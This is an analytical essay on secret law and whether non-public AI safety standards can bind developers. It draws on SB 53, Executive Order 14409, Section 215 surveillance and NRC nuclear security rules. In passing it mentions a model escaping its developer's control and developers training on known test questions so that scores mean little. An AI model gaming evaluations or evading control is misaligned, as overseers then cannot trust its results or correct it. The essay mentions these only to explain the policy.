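# Whether AI safety standards can bind institutions while remaining non-public

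## How a rule can bind without being public

A non-public rule is one that an organisation must follow but the public cannot freely read. Governments issue classified directives to their own agencies. Legislatures make technical standards written by private bodies part of the law, and those bodies continue to sell the text. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) publish their rules for testing their systems for danger, sometimes with passages blacked out. More recently, the White House finished a framework for testing the most capable AI models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to the CBS News report *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

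Secret law is a narrower term. Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University, defines it, in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), as legal authority that people must obey even though the government has classified it or otherwise kept it from the public. The practice is old. *The New Era of Secret Law* (Goitein, 2016) describes three statutes on the occupation of disputed territory in Florida that the US Congress passed around the War of 1812. They were law even though none of them became public until 1818.

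Unpublished rules can be law because the usual tests for what counts as law do not require publication. Goitein counts a government pronouncement as law if officials treat it as binding and it sets a standard for future conduct rather than ordering a single act. *Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) uses a similar test, under which a memorandum, manual or legal opinion is law, whatever its title, if it lays down general rules that the relevant officials regard as binding on them. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made publicity a condition of law, but Manes leaves that condition out, arguing that it would rule out secret law without debate.

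These AI rules concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Because that level keeps changing, lawmakers use a measurable proxy. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law that the archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A safety framework is a developer's written rules for testing its models for severe risks and for what it must do when a model reaches a risk threshold. SB 53 lists risks including expert-level help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control.

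AI safety standards can contain sensitive details. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon needs questions about making one, along with the correct answers. A precise description of a safeguard, or of how a company protects its model weights, may show an attacker where the protection fails. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces.) A developer that knows the test questions in advance can also train a model on them, and the score then means little.

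### Who can read a rule

Rules can be public to different degrees. Anyone can read an ordinary statute for free, but some rules are open only to people who pay, such as the technical standards of ASTM International, a non-profit publisher. In *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, Judge Restrepo (2026) rejected ASTM's description of its standards as available to the public, because ASTM provides them only to paying customers.

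Other rules are disclosed only to the organisations that must carry them out. Manes cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on US intelligence surveillance and classifies many of its opinions. The government may show an opinion to security-cleared lawyers at the telephone companies that must carry out the surveillance, but those lawyers may not tell anyone. In the most secretive cases, only the enforcer knows the rule. US officials long kept secret the criteria for adding people to the No-Fly List, which bars them from air travel, and for removing them from it, so a traveller barred from a flight could not look up the grounds.

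Manes and Goitein both count a law as secret whenever the public cannot read it, even if Congress or a few cleared lawyers can. That definition makes sense for their purpose, which is democratic control. For an organisation under a duty, exactly who can read the law matters more. A telephone company needs the text in order to obey it, but it can obey even if no one else can read it.

### What makes it bind

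A rule's binding force can come from several sources other than publication. The most familiar is a statute or another act of legal authority, such as a regulation or a presidential directive. A legislature can also make an outside document binding by naming it in a law without reprinting its text, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Philadelphia's building code adopts the 2018 International Building Code, a model code from a private council, which itself refers to ASTM standards for steel and aluminium. Restrepo noted that a firm may face consequences for breaking a standard whose text appears nowhere in the public code.

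A regulator can license an activity on certain terms and withdraw the licence if the operator breaks them. Those terms may be in a document that only the regulator and the operator hold. A contract also binds only those who sign it, and private terms are normal in contracts. For instance, a developer that gives a government a model to test may sign confidentiality terms that outsiders never see.

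Under SB 53, the state can enforce a developer's public safety promises. The law requires a large frontier developer, defined as one whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If the company breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An analysis for the California Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach", and the description fits because the company chooses the thresholds that the state enforces. The company can also change its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

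Finally, a rule can bind because institutions fear what officials may do. According to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June 2026 that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the Trump administration, and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Earlier that month the President had signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a testing framework that it describes as voluntary. The legal site Just Security pointed out that the order invokes no statute that would allow compulsory licensing. But the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), called the framework voluntary "in name only".

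Whether fear makes a rule "binding" depends partly on how the word is defined. A company that holds back a product because officials might otherwise retaliate behaves much like a company under a legal duty. But a legal duty has defined limits, so a company that has met it can say so to a judge and carry on, whereas a company guessing at what officials want cannot be sure when it has done enough. The Axios newsletter *AI+ Government* described the administration's wider conduct towards the industry as case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

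The four kinds of non-public rule most relevant to AI combine these answers in different ways.

| Rule | Who can read it | What makes it bind |
|---|---|---|
| Secret presidential directives | Officials, and others whom they choose to inform | The President's legal authority |
| Paywalled technical standards | Anyone who pays | A law that names the standard |
| Company safety frameworks with parts withheld | Anyone, free of charge, apart from the missing passages | In California, a public promise that the Attorney General can enforce |
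| US framework for testing frontier models | Officials and a select group of companies | No declared legal duty; fear of what officials may do |

Goitein found that every administration she examined withheld a substantial majority of its national security directives when it issued them. The entry for the US testing framework relies on Fortune (2026), which reported in August that only participating companies would learn the details. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed access to the framework among the things outsiders could not establish.

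### The parts of a rule

It is easy to speak of a rule as either public or secret, and for most real rules that is too crude. Take this one: a developer may not release a model that scores above T on test D unless safeguards S are in place. D might be a set of questions about growing a dangerous virus, T a score of 60 per cent, and S a filter that blocks such requests together with a check on who is making them. The rule has seven parts that someone could publish or withhold:

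- its existence, the bare fact that there is such a rule;
- its scope, meaning which developers and which models it covers;
- the duty, here to hold back release until S is in place;
- the threshold T;
- the test method, such as how many attempts the model gets, what tools it may use and who marks the answers;
- the test questions in D;
- the results, meaning what a particular model scored and what the testers found when they examined its safeguards.

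Although results are a product of the rule rather than part of its text, they belong on the list because without them nobody can tell whether a developer complied.

Few people would call school examinations secret, although parts of them are confidential. An examining board publishes the syllabus, the format and the pass mark, but it withholds the questions until the day of the examination and sends each result only to the candidate.

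Hiding a rule's existence changes more than hiding any other part of it. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen calls a secret deep when a small group of officials hides the fact that it is hiding something, and shallow when the public knows that there is something it may not see. Until the leaks of 2013, most Americans did not know that the surveillance court had interpreted a business records law to allow the bulk collection of telephone records, so they could not ask about it. The No-Fly List was a shallower secret because people knew it existed and could sue over its criteria. The US testing framework is also a shallow secret.

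A rule's scope and threshold can be public or non-public. SB 53 states the computing and revenue figures that determine whom it covers. Under Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model", so one number sets both the threshold and the scope. According to The Next Web, that number is classified, while the framework around it is unclassified but unpublished. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes separating the two. Officials would keep the detailed tests classified and publish a rougher screen, based on computing power or capability, that tells developers whether to expect a review.

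Anyone can learn part of what a participating developer would do without seeing the framework, because the order is public. It provides for government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners.

A rule can also require a developer to publish some results and report others to the government. When a large developer releases a new frontier model in California, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. For models it uses internally, it must send a summary of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. California's public records law does not give the public a right to that summary.

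Each part can also appear in more or less detail, which Manes calls granularity. Readers learn almost nothing from a statement that surveillance must respect the Constitution, but an adversary may learn a great deal from the instructions for staff who run a surveillance tool. In Manes's account, most disputes concern levels of detail between these two. One statute lets the FBI demand "electronic communication transactional records" without defining the phrase, and the public learned only through a lawsuit that the FBI had read it to include data that can locate a mobile phone. S in the example can also be stated in more or less detail. "Adequate safeguards" is too vague to hold anyone to, while a filter's full configuration would show people how to get past it.

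Publishing only part of a rule limits what outsiders can judge, and the limits depend on which part is withheld. Readers can't interpret a published threshold T of 60 per cent without knowing what D measures and how hard it is. Publishing the method without the threshold lets outsiders judge whether the test is any good, but not whether a given model should have passed.

### Following, contesting and checking

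How well a non-public rule works depends on whether the institution it binds can follow it, whether that institution can contest it, and whether anyone outside can tell that the institution followed it.

A developer normally has to know a rule beforehand to follow it. If it cannot see T, it cannot plan a model around it. It can still comply if officials give it a verdict on each model. Executive Order 14409 provides for something like this by letting developers ask whether a model under development is covered. But the developer is then obeying a series of decisions, and it cannot predict the next one or know whether a competitor got the same treatment.

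To contest a rule, an institution needs a decision to object to and somebody who can overrule the official who applied it. A company that loses a licence can challenge that decision in court, but a company that agreed to wait has no decision to challenge. Just Security predicted that the courts would block any compulsory permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. That may well be right, but the argument helps only a company that can show it was compelled. A voluntary arrangement with weak legal footing could therefore be harder to challenge than a strict law.

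Checking from outside is the hardest of the three, because the outsider usually lacks the text. Tech Policy Press asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could say what makes a model covered. For the example rule, an outsider would need to know T, the model's score and the state of S, or have good reason to trust someone who does. SB 53 gives outsiders some of the information they need. A developer may remove passages from its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years, which gives an investigator time to compare what the company promised with what it did.

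## The case against secret law and the replies to it

Most arguments against secret law concern a state that hides rules from its citizens. A non-public AI rule may instead bind only a few companies, all of which have read it. Whether an argument against secret law still applies to such a rule depends on why it requires laws to be public.

### Publication in legal philosophy

In *The Morality of Law*, Fuller (1969) described eight ways to fail to make law and illustrated them with an inept king named Rex. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists one of them as failing to publicise the rules, or at least to make them available to the party they affect. The other seven on its list are deciding every issue ad hoc, legislating retroactively, making rules that nobody can understand, making rules that contradict each other, making rules that nobody can obey, changing the rules too often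 for people to keep up, and enforcing something other than the stated rules.

On that wording, a ruler who gives the text to everyone it binds has not failed. But Fuller had other reasons for wanting laws published. In passages Goitein quotes, Fuller wrote that publication exposes laws to public criticism, and that without it nothing checks officials who disregard them. He accepted that few people bother to read the law, but thought publication worth the trouble if one person in a hundred did. That person could be someone the law does not bind.

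Other philosophers deny that a rule must be public to be law. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2022), a page of course notes, contrasts Fuller with H.L.A. Hart. For Hart, a rule is law, whatever its content, if it passes the tests its legal system recognises, such as majorities in Congress and the President's signature. On this view, a secret rule can be valid law and still be objectionable.

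Under Immanuel Kant's publicity principle, a test of justice, an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. The philosopher David Luban, whom Goitein quotes, explains that this is because a policy that cannot withstand publicity cannot win popular consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several possible meanings of "publicity": that everyone knows the principle or can find it out, that everyone also knows that the others know it, or that people actively debate it. The last meaning is the most demanding and probably does not fit Kant's text.

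Officials can apply Kant's test in private, by imagining what the public would think. Manes regards that as a weak safeguard, because the officials then answer only to a hypothetical public. Still, the test separates secret practices that a regulator could acknowledge from those it could not. For example, a regulator could announce that it examines AI models with unpublished questions without undermining the examination, but it could hardly announce that it waives the pass mark for companies it favors.

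Christopher Kutz, a law professor at Berkeley, gives a reason against secret law that applies even to people who will never use the law. He argues that people learn from their society's law what the society stands for, so secret law, in words Goitein quotes, "severs me from membership in my state". His example is torture. A citizen who will never interrogate anyone or be interrogated still has a stake in whether the state permits it. Citizens seem to have a similar stake in how much risk of a mass-casualty attack their government accepts in return for more capable AI models, but not in the wording of a single question on a virology test. Kutz's argument therefore supports publishing the duty and the level of risk far more strongly than publishing the test questions.

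### Secret law and secret implementation

Governments keep many secrets that few people object to, such as the target of a wiretap. Goitein therefore has to explain why hiding a law is worse than hiding what officials do under it. One reason is that an ill-judged operation may be over within days, while a secret legal opinion stays in force until someone overturns it. Jack Goldsmith took charge of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) in 2003 and found that its secret memoranda permitting torture were "sloppily reasoned". He withdrew them about two years after the office issued them, which no head of the office had done before. A law also governs many cases, so a mistake in it has wider effects. Goitein adds Kutz's point about membership.

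The legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser derives a similar distinction from the US Constitution. In her view, officials may carry out a law in secret, but their actions must be traceable to a public law. Goitein herself raises the obvious objection that a public law does not help much if officials break it in secret. She replies that an administration is unlikely to run a programme that violates a published law without first writing a secret legal opinion to protect itself, so the damage can still be traced to secret law.

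Goitein also tried to count secret laws, using public records, interviews and requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for government records, subject to listed exemptions. Agencies do not track their own secrecy, so the figures are partial:

- OLC, whose opinions bind the executive branch, classified at least 20 per cent of the opinions it issued between 1998 and 2013.
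- At least 74 OLC opinions, memoranda and letters on national security from 2002 to 2009 were still entirely classified in 2016.
- The United States entered into 807 secret agreements with other countries between 2004 and 2014, which was 42 per cent of all its international agreements in that period.
- Between 25 and 30 opinions or orders of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court from mid-2003 to mid-2013, all of which the Attorney General considered significant, were still classified.
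- Since the late 1970s, Congress has passed 124 provisions that purport to give classified text the force of law, by Dakota Rudesill's count.

These numbers show that secret law is common, but they don't distinguish trivial rules from momentous ones. To do that, Manes considers, besides granularity and depth, how much a secret rule affects people outside government, whether a reader of the public law could have foreseen it, and how long the secrecy will last. Secret rules about whom military drones may kill are much more serious than secret rules for maintaining the drones, which harm hardly anyone. Nobody would be surprised if the FBI secretly read a statute on telephone "toll billing records" to include mobile phones.

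Manes also argues that secret law deters people from lawful activity because they cannot tell what will attract official attention. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the argument. One study Manes cites, by Jonathon Penney, found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell after the surveillance leaks of 2013. Readers stayed away after learning about the surveillance, so the study measures the effect of known surveillance and does not isolate the effect of hiding the rules.

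### Section 215, from public statute to secret reading

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act shows how a public statute can acquire a secret meaning. Congress passed the Act in October 2001, after the 11 September attacks. The section's published text let the FBI ask the surveillance court to order a business to hand over "any tangible things" for a terrorism or foreign intelligence investigation.

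In *Is “Secret Law” Really Either?* (2014), Christopher Donesa, chief counsel to the House intelligence committee from 2004 to 2013, traced what happened next. In early October 2001, before the Act had passed, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. These records did not include what callers said. The President relied on his own constitutional powers and on Congress's resolution authorising military force, so the programme did not at first rest on Section 215.

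In 2006 Congress tightened the section by requiring the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records it wanted were relevant to an authorised investigation. In May of that year *USA Today* reported that telephone companies were voluntarily giving the NSA their call records. According to Manes, the companies then stopped and insisted on a court order. The surveillance court granted one on 24 May. It accepted that the NSA could collect vast numbers of irrelevant records as long as relevant ones were probably among them, and for seven years it issued no written opinion explaining why.

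Some members of Congress knew about the programme. The Justice Department offered briefings to the judiciary committees in January 2007. In December 2009 and February 2011 it sent the intelligence committees a classified description of the programme and asked them to make it available to every member before votes on renewing Section 215. Congress extended the section for a year in 2010 and for four years in 2011. Some members later complained that the 2011 description had never reached them.

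Civil liberties groups lobbied hard against Section 215, but they mistakenly thought the main danger was that the FBI would look at people's library records. A few senators knew better but could not say so, and Manes describes how they resorted to vague hypotheticals to avoid revealing classified law. In December 2012 the Senate voted 54 to 37 against an amendment on publishing the court's significant opinions.

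In June 2013 *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. Outside experts soon found problems that the court had apparently missed. Computer scientists calculated that the programme's rules probably let analysts review the calling histories of millions of people, though the NSA had marked only a few thousand numbers as suspicious. Lawyers pointed to a 2012 Supreme Court case in which five justices had suggested that collecting enough data about a person might trigger constitutional protection. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected the secret reading as inconsistent with the statute. Congress let the authority lapse for two days that June, then replaced bulk collection with a narrower programme under public rules. The new law also requires the government to release the court's significant opinions, at least in redacted or summarised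 form, and creates a panel of independent lawyers whom the court can ask for a view other than the government's.

This is strong evidence that secrecy kept a mistake in place, since the same legislature changed course once voters could see what it had renewed. But the leak revealed the programme and its legal basis together, so nobody can say how much of the reaction was to the secret law and how much to the surveillance. The government had long maintained that it could not publish the legal basis without exposing the programme. Goitein answers that the statutes on criminal wiretaps describe what investigators may do in just as much detail, and nobody in the intelligence agencies wants those hidden. She also notes that officials expected the narrower programme, with its public rules, to give them the tools they needed.

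### Replies in defence of secrecy

Donesa denies that Section 215 was secret law, arguing that it was public and validly enacted. Congress attached no classified annex to the PATRIOT Act and held no closed session on it. House rules, which rest on an express constitutional power, gave the intelligence committee exclusive oversight of intelligence sources and methods and restricted what it could tell other members. Legislators who voted to renew the section without knowing the details were relying on colleagues whom the House had chosen for that purpose. It is also not unusual for a statute to be applied more broadly than its supporters had in mind. Governments have cited the 2001 resolution on military force, whose operative part is one sentence long, to justify operations in ten countries.

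Claire Eagan, a judge of the surveillance court, took a similar view in August 2013. She considered it unnecessary to ask how many of the 535 members of Congress had learned about the programme, because they all had the opportunity to do so.

The two sides disagree about whether the law is the text or the authoritative reading of it. If only the text counts, Section 215 was never secret. Manes and Goitein count the reading as law because officials followed it, and they note that an ordinary reader of "relevant to an authorized investigation" would not have guessed that it covered every domestic telephone call. Donesa shows that a statute can be valid even if many of the people who voted for it misunderstood it, but that point concerns legislators. The public, unlike them, had no classified letter to consult. Donesa's legal support has also weakened, because one of the two cited rulings that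 Congress had ratified the secret reading was already under appeal, and the appeals court later rejected the reading.

Nelson (2019), in *Secret Law Revisited*, distinguishes secret laws from merely obscure ones, which are available but little known. Nelson argues that obscure laws are not necessarily wrong, and objects to obscurity only when it works against citizens' need for information. The text of Section 215 was at worst obscure, but its official interpretation was secret and misled people who studied the text.

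Another reply is that critics blame secrecy for a problem of drafting. The legal scholar Jonathan Hafetz argued in 2016, in Manes's summary, that national security law often consists of loose standards that tend to widen officials' discretion. In such cases the government may have no detailed rules to disclose. Hafetz is right that publication cannot cure vagueness. Section 215 suffered from both vagueness and secrecy. The loose word "relevant" made the court's reading possible, and secrecy kept outsiders from learning what that reading was.

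Even Fuller allowed that a government must sometimes keep the details of a law secret and "bow to grim necessity". *The Many Faces of Secrecy* calls this suggestion quaint, because governments now keep secrets routinely. Fuller's exception was also narrow. His example was a legislature voting money for military research, and a decision to fund one project sets no standard for anyone's future conduct, so hiding a general rule needs a further reason.

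The usual reason for keeping a rule secret is that people who know it can get around it. Tax authorities, for example, do not publish how they choose whom to audit. Manes accepts that this can justify secrecy, but only if disclosure would really help people evade the rule and evasion would cripple a legitimate function of government. Almost any rule is a little easier to evade once people know it. Nearly every American police force publishes its policy on the use of force, even though a suspect could in theory exploit it.

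The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh defends secret law on bolder grounds in *Logically Private Laws* (2018). In an earlier draft, he argued that a well-meaning but misguided public may destroy laws that are in its own interest. Manes objects that this lets insiders overrule voters, and that the fear behind it looks exaggerated. Congress authorised President Bush's warrantless wiretapping by statute after it was exposed, and also authorised the military commissions that the Supreme Court had struck down. Torture is an exception, since President Obama repudiated it.

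### When every institution bound by a rule has read it

A narrower defence of secrecy could cover many AI rules. It holds that secrecy wrongs only people who must obey a rule they cannot read, so a government does enough if it shows the rule to everyone bound by it.

The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen provided the terms for this defence in a 1984 article on criminal law. Conduct rules set out how the public should behave, and decision rules set out how officials should respond to that behaviour. "Do not evade tax" is a conduct rule, while a prosecutor's internal policy on which evaders to charge is a decision rule. To obey the law, people need to know the conduct rule but not the decision rule. According to Manes, Dan-Cohen held that the legitimacy of hidden decision rules depends on weighing the competing moral considerations.

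Suppose the government applies the earlier rule to five developers and gives each of them the full text in confidence. The rule bars them from releasing a model that scores above T on test D unless safeguards S are in place. It is a conduct rule for the developers and a decision rule for the officials who block or allow a release, and both groups have read it. But Dan-Cohen's scheme has only these two audiences, and the people the rule is meant to protect are a third.

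Private notice guides developers well, because each one can plan its models around T and build S in advance. It also gives fair warning, so a developer that breaks the rule cannot say that it did not know. For this to work, the text and any amendments must reach developers before the conduct they govern, and the engineers who build the safeguards must be allowed to see what the lawyers have seen. A government that meets these conditions avoids Rex's failure to inform and largely answers the argument about deterring lawful conduct, because each company knows what the rule allows.

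Equal treatment is harder to secure. A developer that has read the rule still cannot tell whether officials waived it for a competitor, or even whether the competitor received the same text. Letting the five developers compare their copies would help them check the text. Publishing the rule would let customers, journalists and rival firms question a release that seemed to break it, though they would also need the scores to tell whether officials had granted a waiver.

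Democratic correction fares worst, and the Section 215 orders show why. The telephone companies knew what those orders required and had a right to challenge them in court, but Goitein found only one known challenge by any company to a surveillance order before 2013. The companies had little incentive to object, because the loss of privacy fell on their customers. Five AI developers would have a similar bias. They would complain if T were so low that it held back harmless models, because delay costs them money. If T were too high, they would have less reason to complain, and the people exposed to the danger could not read the rule. Corrections would therefore tend to raise T. *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) makes the related point that agencies give public reasons for their rules so that the people affected can assess them. Those people far outnumber the companies that must comply.

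Third parties cannot rely on a rule they have never seen, either. For years the US government classified the rules on what the NSA could do with Americans' communications collected while targeting foreigners. The analysts who had to follow the rules could read them, but the Americans whom the rules protected did not know what protection they had and could not have identified a breach. Manes argues that this secrecy hid mostly safeguards and little about the surveillance itself. The government released the rules, with some redactions, after *The Guardian* had published them. In the AI example, a hospital that buys a model, or an insurer that covers the hospital, would want to know whether the developer must maintain S or may drop it next month.

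The last group is newcomers, the organisations that a rule comes to cover after the government has handed out its five copies. A sixth developer might spend heavily on training a model before learning that T exists or what it is, while its established rivals have planned for T from the start. The government could offer the text to any company that asks, but officials would then have to decide which applicants are serious, and a start-up would have to reveal its plans to the government to find out what the law requires of it.

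## Secret security rules for nuclear plants, airports and pipelines

Long before anyone proposed non-public rules for AI, governments required companies to follow security rules that the public could not read. In the United States, nuclear plants, airlines and pipeline operators have all followed such rules, which the government gives only to the companies. A short statutory provision about notice allows an agency to enforce a rule it has not published.

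### Notice to those who must comply

Federal agencies normally have to publish their general rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Under the U.S. Code's *5 U.S.C. § 552 Public Information*, a rule that an agency should have published but didn't may not adversely affect anyone, except to the extent that the person has "actual and timely notice of the terms thereof". The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, pointed out that the Federal Register Act has a similar effect.

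The exception lets an agency give a company an unpublished rule and then enforce it against that company. Case notes by Access Reports, a newsletter on information law, cite the 1981 appeals court decision *Nason v. Kennebec County CETA* for this point.

The wording also limits what the agency can do. "Actual" notice means the company knew about the rule, whereas publication counts as notice even to people who never read the Federal Register. "Timely" presumably means early enough to act on, so an agency can't produce the rule after the event. Notice must cover "the terms", so knowing that some rule exists is not enough. Since the exception applies only "to the extent" of the notice, an agency that reveals half a rule should be able to enforce only that half.

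A related provision of the U.S. Code usually requires an agency to publish a proposed rule before adopting it, but not if the agency names everyone subject to the rule and serves it on them personally, or if they have actual notice in some other way. An agency that regulates a handful of named companies can therefore consult them directly and leave the public out. The duty to publish also has security exceptions, and Goitein found that many intelligence agencies had stretched them to cover nearly all their substantive rules.

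The notice provision does little for the people a rule protects. According to Access Reports, a challenger must claim that the failure to publish harmed them, or that they could have acted differently had they known about the rule. Someone who lives beside a nuclear plant has no duties under the plant's security rules, so the government has nothing to enforce against them, and they have little basis for a court challenge under the provision.

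### The attack a nuclear plant must withstand

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States and requires each one to be able to defeat a defined attack, called the design basis threat. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* explains that the threat is a general description of the attackers a plant must defend against "with high assurance".

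The first design basis threat, from 1977, covered saboteurs with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. In 1994 the NRC added vehicle bombs, partly because of the 1993 World Trade Center attack. After 11 September 2001 it tightened security by secret order. *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the Ninth Circuit's judgment on the rule that eventually followed, lists three of these emergency orders, from February 2002, January 2003 and April 2003. They required plants to make a wide variety of improvements, and the April 2003 order raised the design basis threat itself.

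Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California nuclear safety group, sued the NRC. They argued that it had unlawfully revised a public regulation without following the proper procedure. The plants had received the orders and could hardly claim they lacked notice, so the complaint had to be about the public's part in making the rule. The NRC then agreed to a public rulemaking, which made the lawsuit moot, so no court decided whether the secret revision had been lawful.

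The rulemaking drew 919 comments and ended with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007). Anyone can read the resulting regulation, which eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* reproduces as it stood in July 2026. A reactor must withstand well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to destroy. They may attack as one group or as several groups through different entrances, and an insider may help them by disabling alarms or joining the fight. They carry explosives, incapacitating agents and automatic weapons with silencers. The regulation also covers cyberattacks and bombs delivered by land vehicle or boat.

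The rule does not state the number of attackers, the size of their bombs or their exact weapons. Specific weapons and ammunition are listed in separate "adversary characteristics documents", which are either classified or Safeguards Information, a category of protected information about nuclear security. A person needs both clearance and a "need to know" to read them. While the rule was open for comment, the NRC shared drafts with the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, and with the states of New Jersey and Illinois. It decided that other interested parties did not necessarily have a need to know.

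Of the parts of a rule described earlier, the existence, scope and duty are public, and most of the threshold is secret. The NRC, however, maintains that the published regulation contains every legal requirement and that the withheld documents are unenforceable guidance on how to comply.

Citizen groups called this arrangement secret rulemaking, because the NRC could alter the specifics without telling the public. Industry commenters also objected. They wanted the NRC to incorporate the documents into the regulation by reference, so that companies would have a proper say in any changes. The NRC refused, partly because incorporation might have exposed the documents to public disclosure. It confirmed that it could revise the documents without changing the regulation, as long as the revisions stayed within the published text.

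The NRC also argued that the public did not need the documents to comment usefully, because people had submitted views on the number of attackers, the amount of explosives and the types of weapons. Several had said that a plant should be ready for about 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September. The NRC disagreed, replying that one official report had treated the hijackings as four separate but coordinated attacks, while the FBI had counted them as one act. It said it had weighed such views in a larger statistical analysis. But it did not disclose the number it had chosen, so commenters could not tell whether they were asking for a higher one.

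The documents are not formally binding, but it is hard to accept that they don't bind anyone in practice. To prepare for "multiple groups", a plant has to hire enough guards to defeat a specific number of people with specific weapons, and the NRC then checks whether the guards can do it.

### Mock attacks and their results

The NRC tests plants' security with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock adversary force attacks the plant. It has run them since 1991. Each plant was at first tested every eight years and, since the 2001 attacks, has been tested every three. A 2005 statute made the three-year interval compulsory. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat as closely as practicable, and the NRC must guard against conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

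King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, described in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* how the NRC judged security exercises at nuclear plants. The leader of the inspection team rated the plant's performance effective, ineffective or, if the result was unclear, indeterminate. An ineffective rating counted as a failure of the plant's protective strategy and led to a "Green" finding, the NRC's term for a problem of very low safety significance. The plant also had to enter the problem in its corrective action programme.

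The public learns much less than the inspectors do. The NRC sends Congress a classified report and an unclassified one each year, and the unclassified report gives industry totals but not results for individual plants. For individual plants, the NRC generally publishes whether a security inspection produced a finding and whether that finding was Green or worse. Under the system King described, a neighbour who saw a Green finding could not tell whether the guards had lost a mock battle or inspectors had found something minor.

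The NRC is now changing these tests. King's staff recommended two exercises in a single visit every three years, because one exercise may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. On 3 April 2026 the commissioners approved an overhaul that favours the plants more. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC will stop leading the exercises by 2028, and its staff will then observe one exercise that the plant conducts. The NRC will still choose the target, but it will drop the outcome labels. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that this should remove a win-or-lose mentality and that plants' knowledge of their own buildings would make the scenarios more realistic.

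The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) adds that the agency keeps the power to review and approve exercise scenarios. The NRC expects security inspections to take about half as many resources as before. The staff paper describes a scoring method that will cap how many features of the design basis threat the attackers may use in one scenario. Industry is developing the method, and the NRC will evaluate it before adopting it.

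Plant staff know their own layouts best, and they may learn more from an exercise they treat as training. But outsiders cannot read the threshold, so they have relied on the NRC to test plants against it independently. After 2028 they will rely on the NRC to supervise each plant's own test. It is also unclear what the public totals will count without the labels.

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed loosening plants' security duties. Its proposal, *modernizing security requirements* (2026), would keep the design basis threat as the benchmark but give plants more freedom in how they meet it. It would remove the minimum of ten armed responders and, with the Commission's prior approval, let a plant rely entirely on police or other outside forces. Each member of a security shift would have to take part in a force-on-force exercise once every three years instead of every year.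 The agency estimates that industry would save between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

Ho Nieh, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the existing rules reflect past threats and technologies. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, disagrees. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he argues that the proposal aims to save reactor owners money, and that police officers have other priorities and too little training to replace a plant's own security force. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations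 completed under the same executive order.

### *Public Citizen v. NRC*

Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace went back to court to challenge the 2007 rule, and the State of New York joined them. They objected mainly that the rule did not require plants to defend against an attack from the air. The NRC had reasoned that plants should have to defend only against attacks that a private security force could reasonably be expected to fight off. It expected other federal agencies to protect against hijacked aircraft, and measures at the plants to limit the damage if one got through.

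The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the rule in July 2009. Guards can fight people who arrive by truck, but the only active defence against an airliner is anti-aircraft weaponry, which private companies do not have. The judges also rejected the argument that the NRC had improperly relied on information the public could not see. The Atomic Energy Act allows the agency to withhold Safeguards Information, and the law on publication exempts material that another statute specifically protects.

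Judge Sidney Thomas agreed that the NRC could withhold the information but dissented on the question of aircraft strikes. The NRC relied on engineering studies that it said confirmed a strike was unlikely to both damage a reactor core and release dangerous radioactivity. But the studies in the court's record, some commissioned by the NRC itself, suggested that some plants might not survive a strike. The agency had not rebutted or even mentioned them. It also had not offered its own studies to the judges for private inspection, even in redacted form, so the court had to take their content "on faith".

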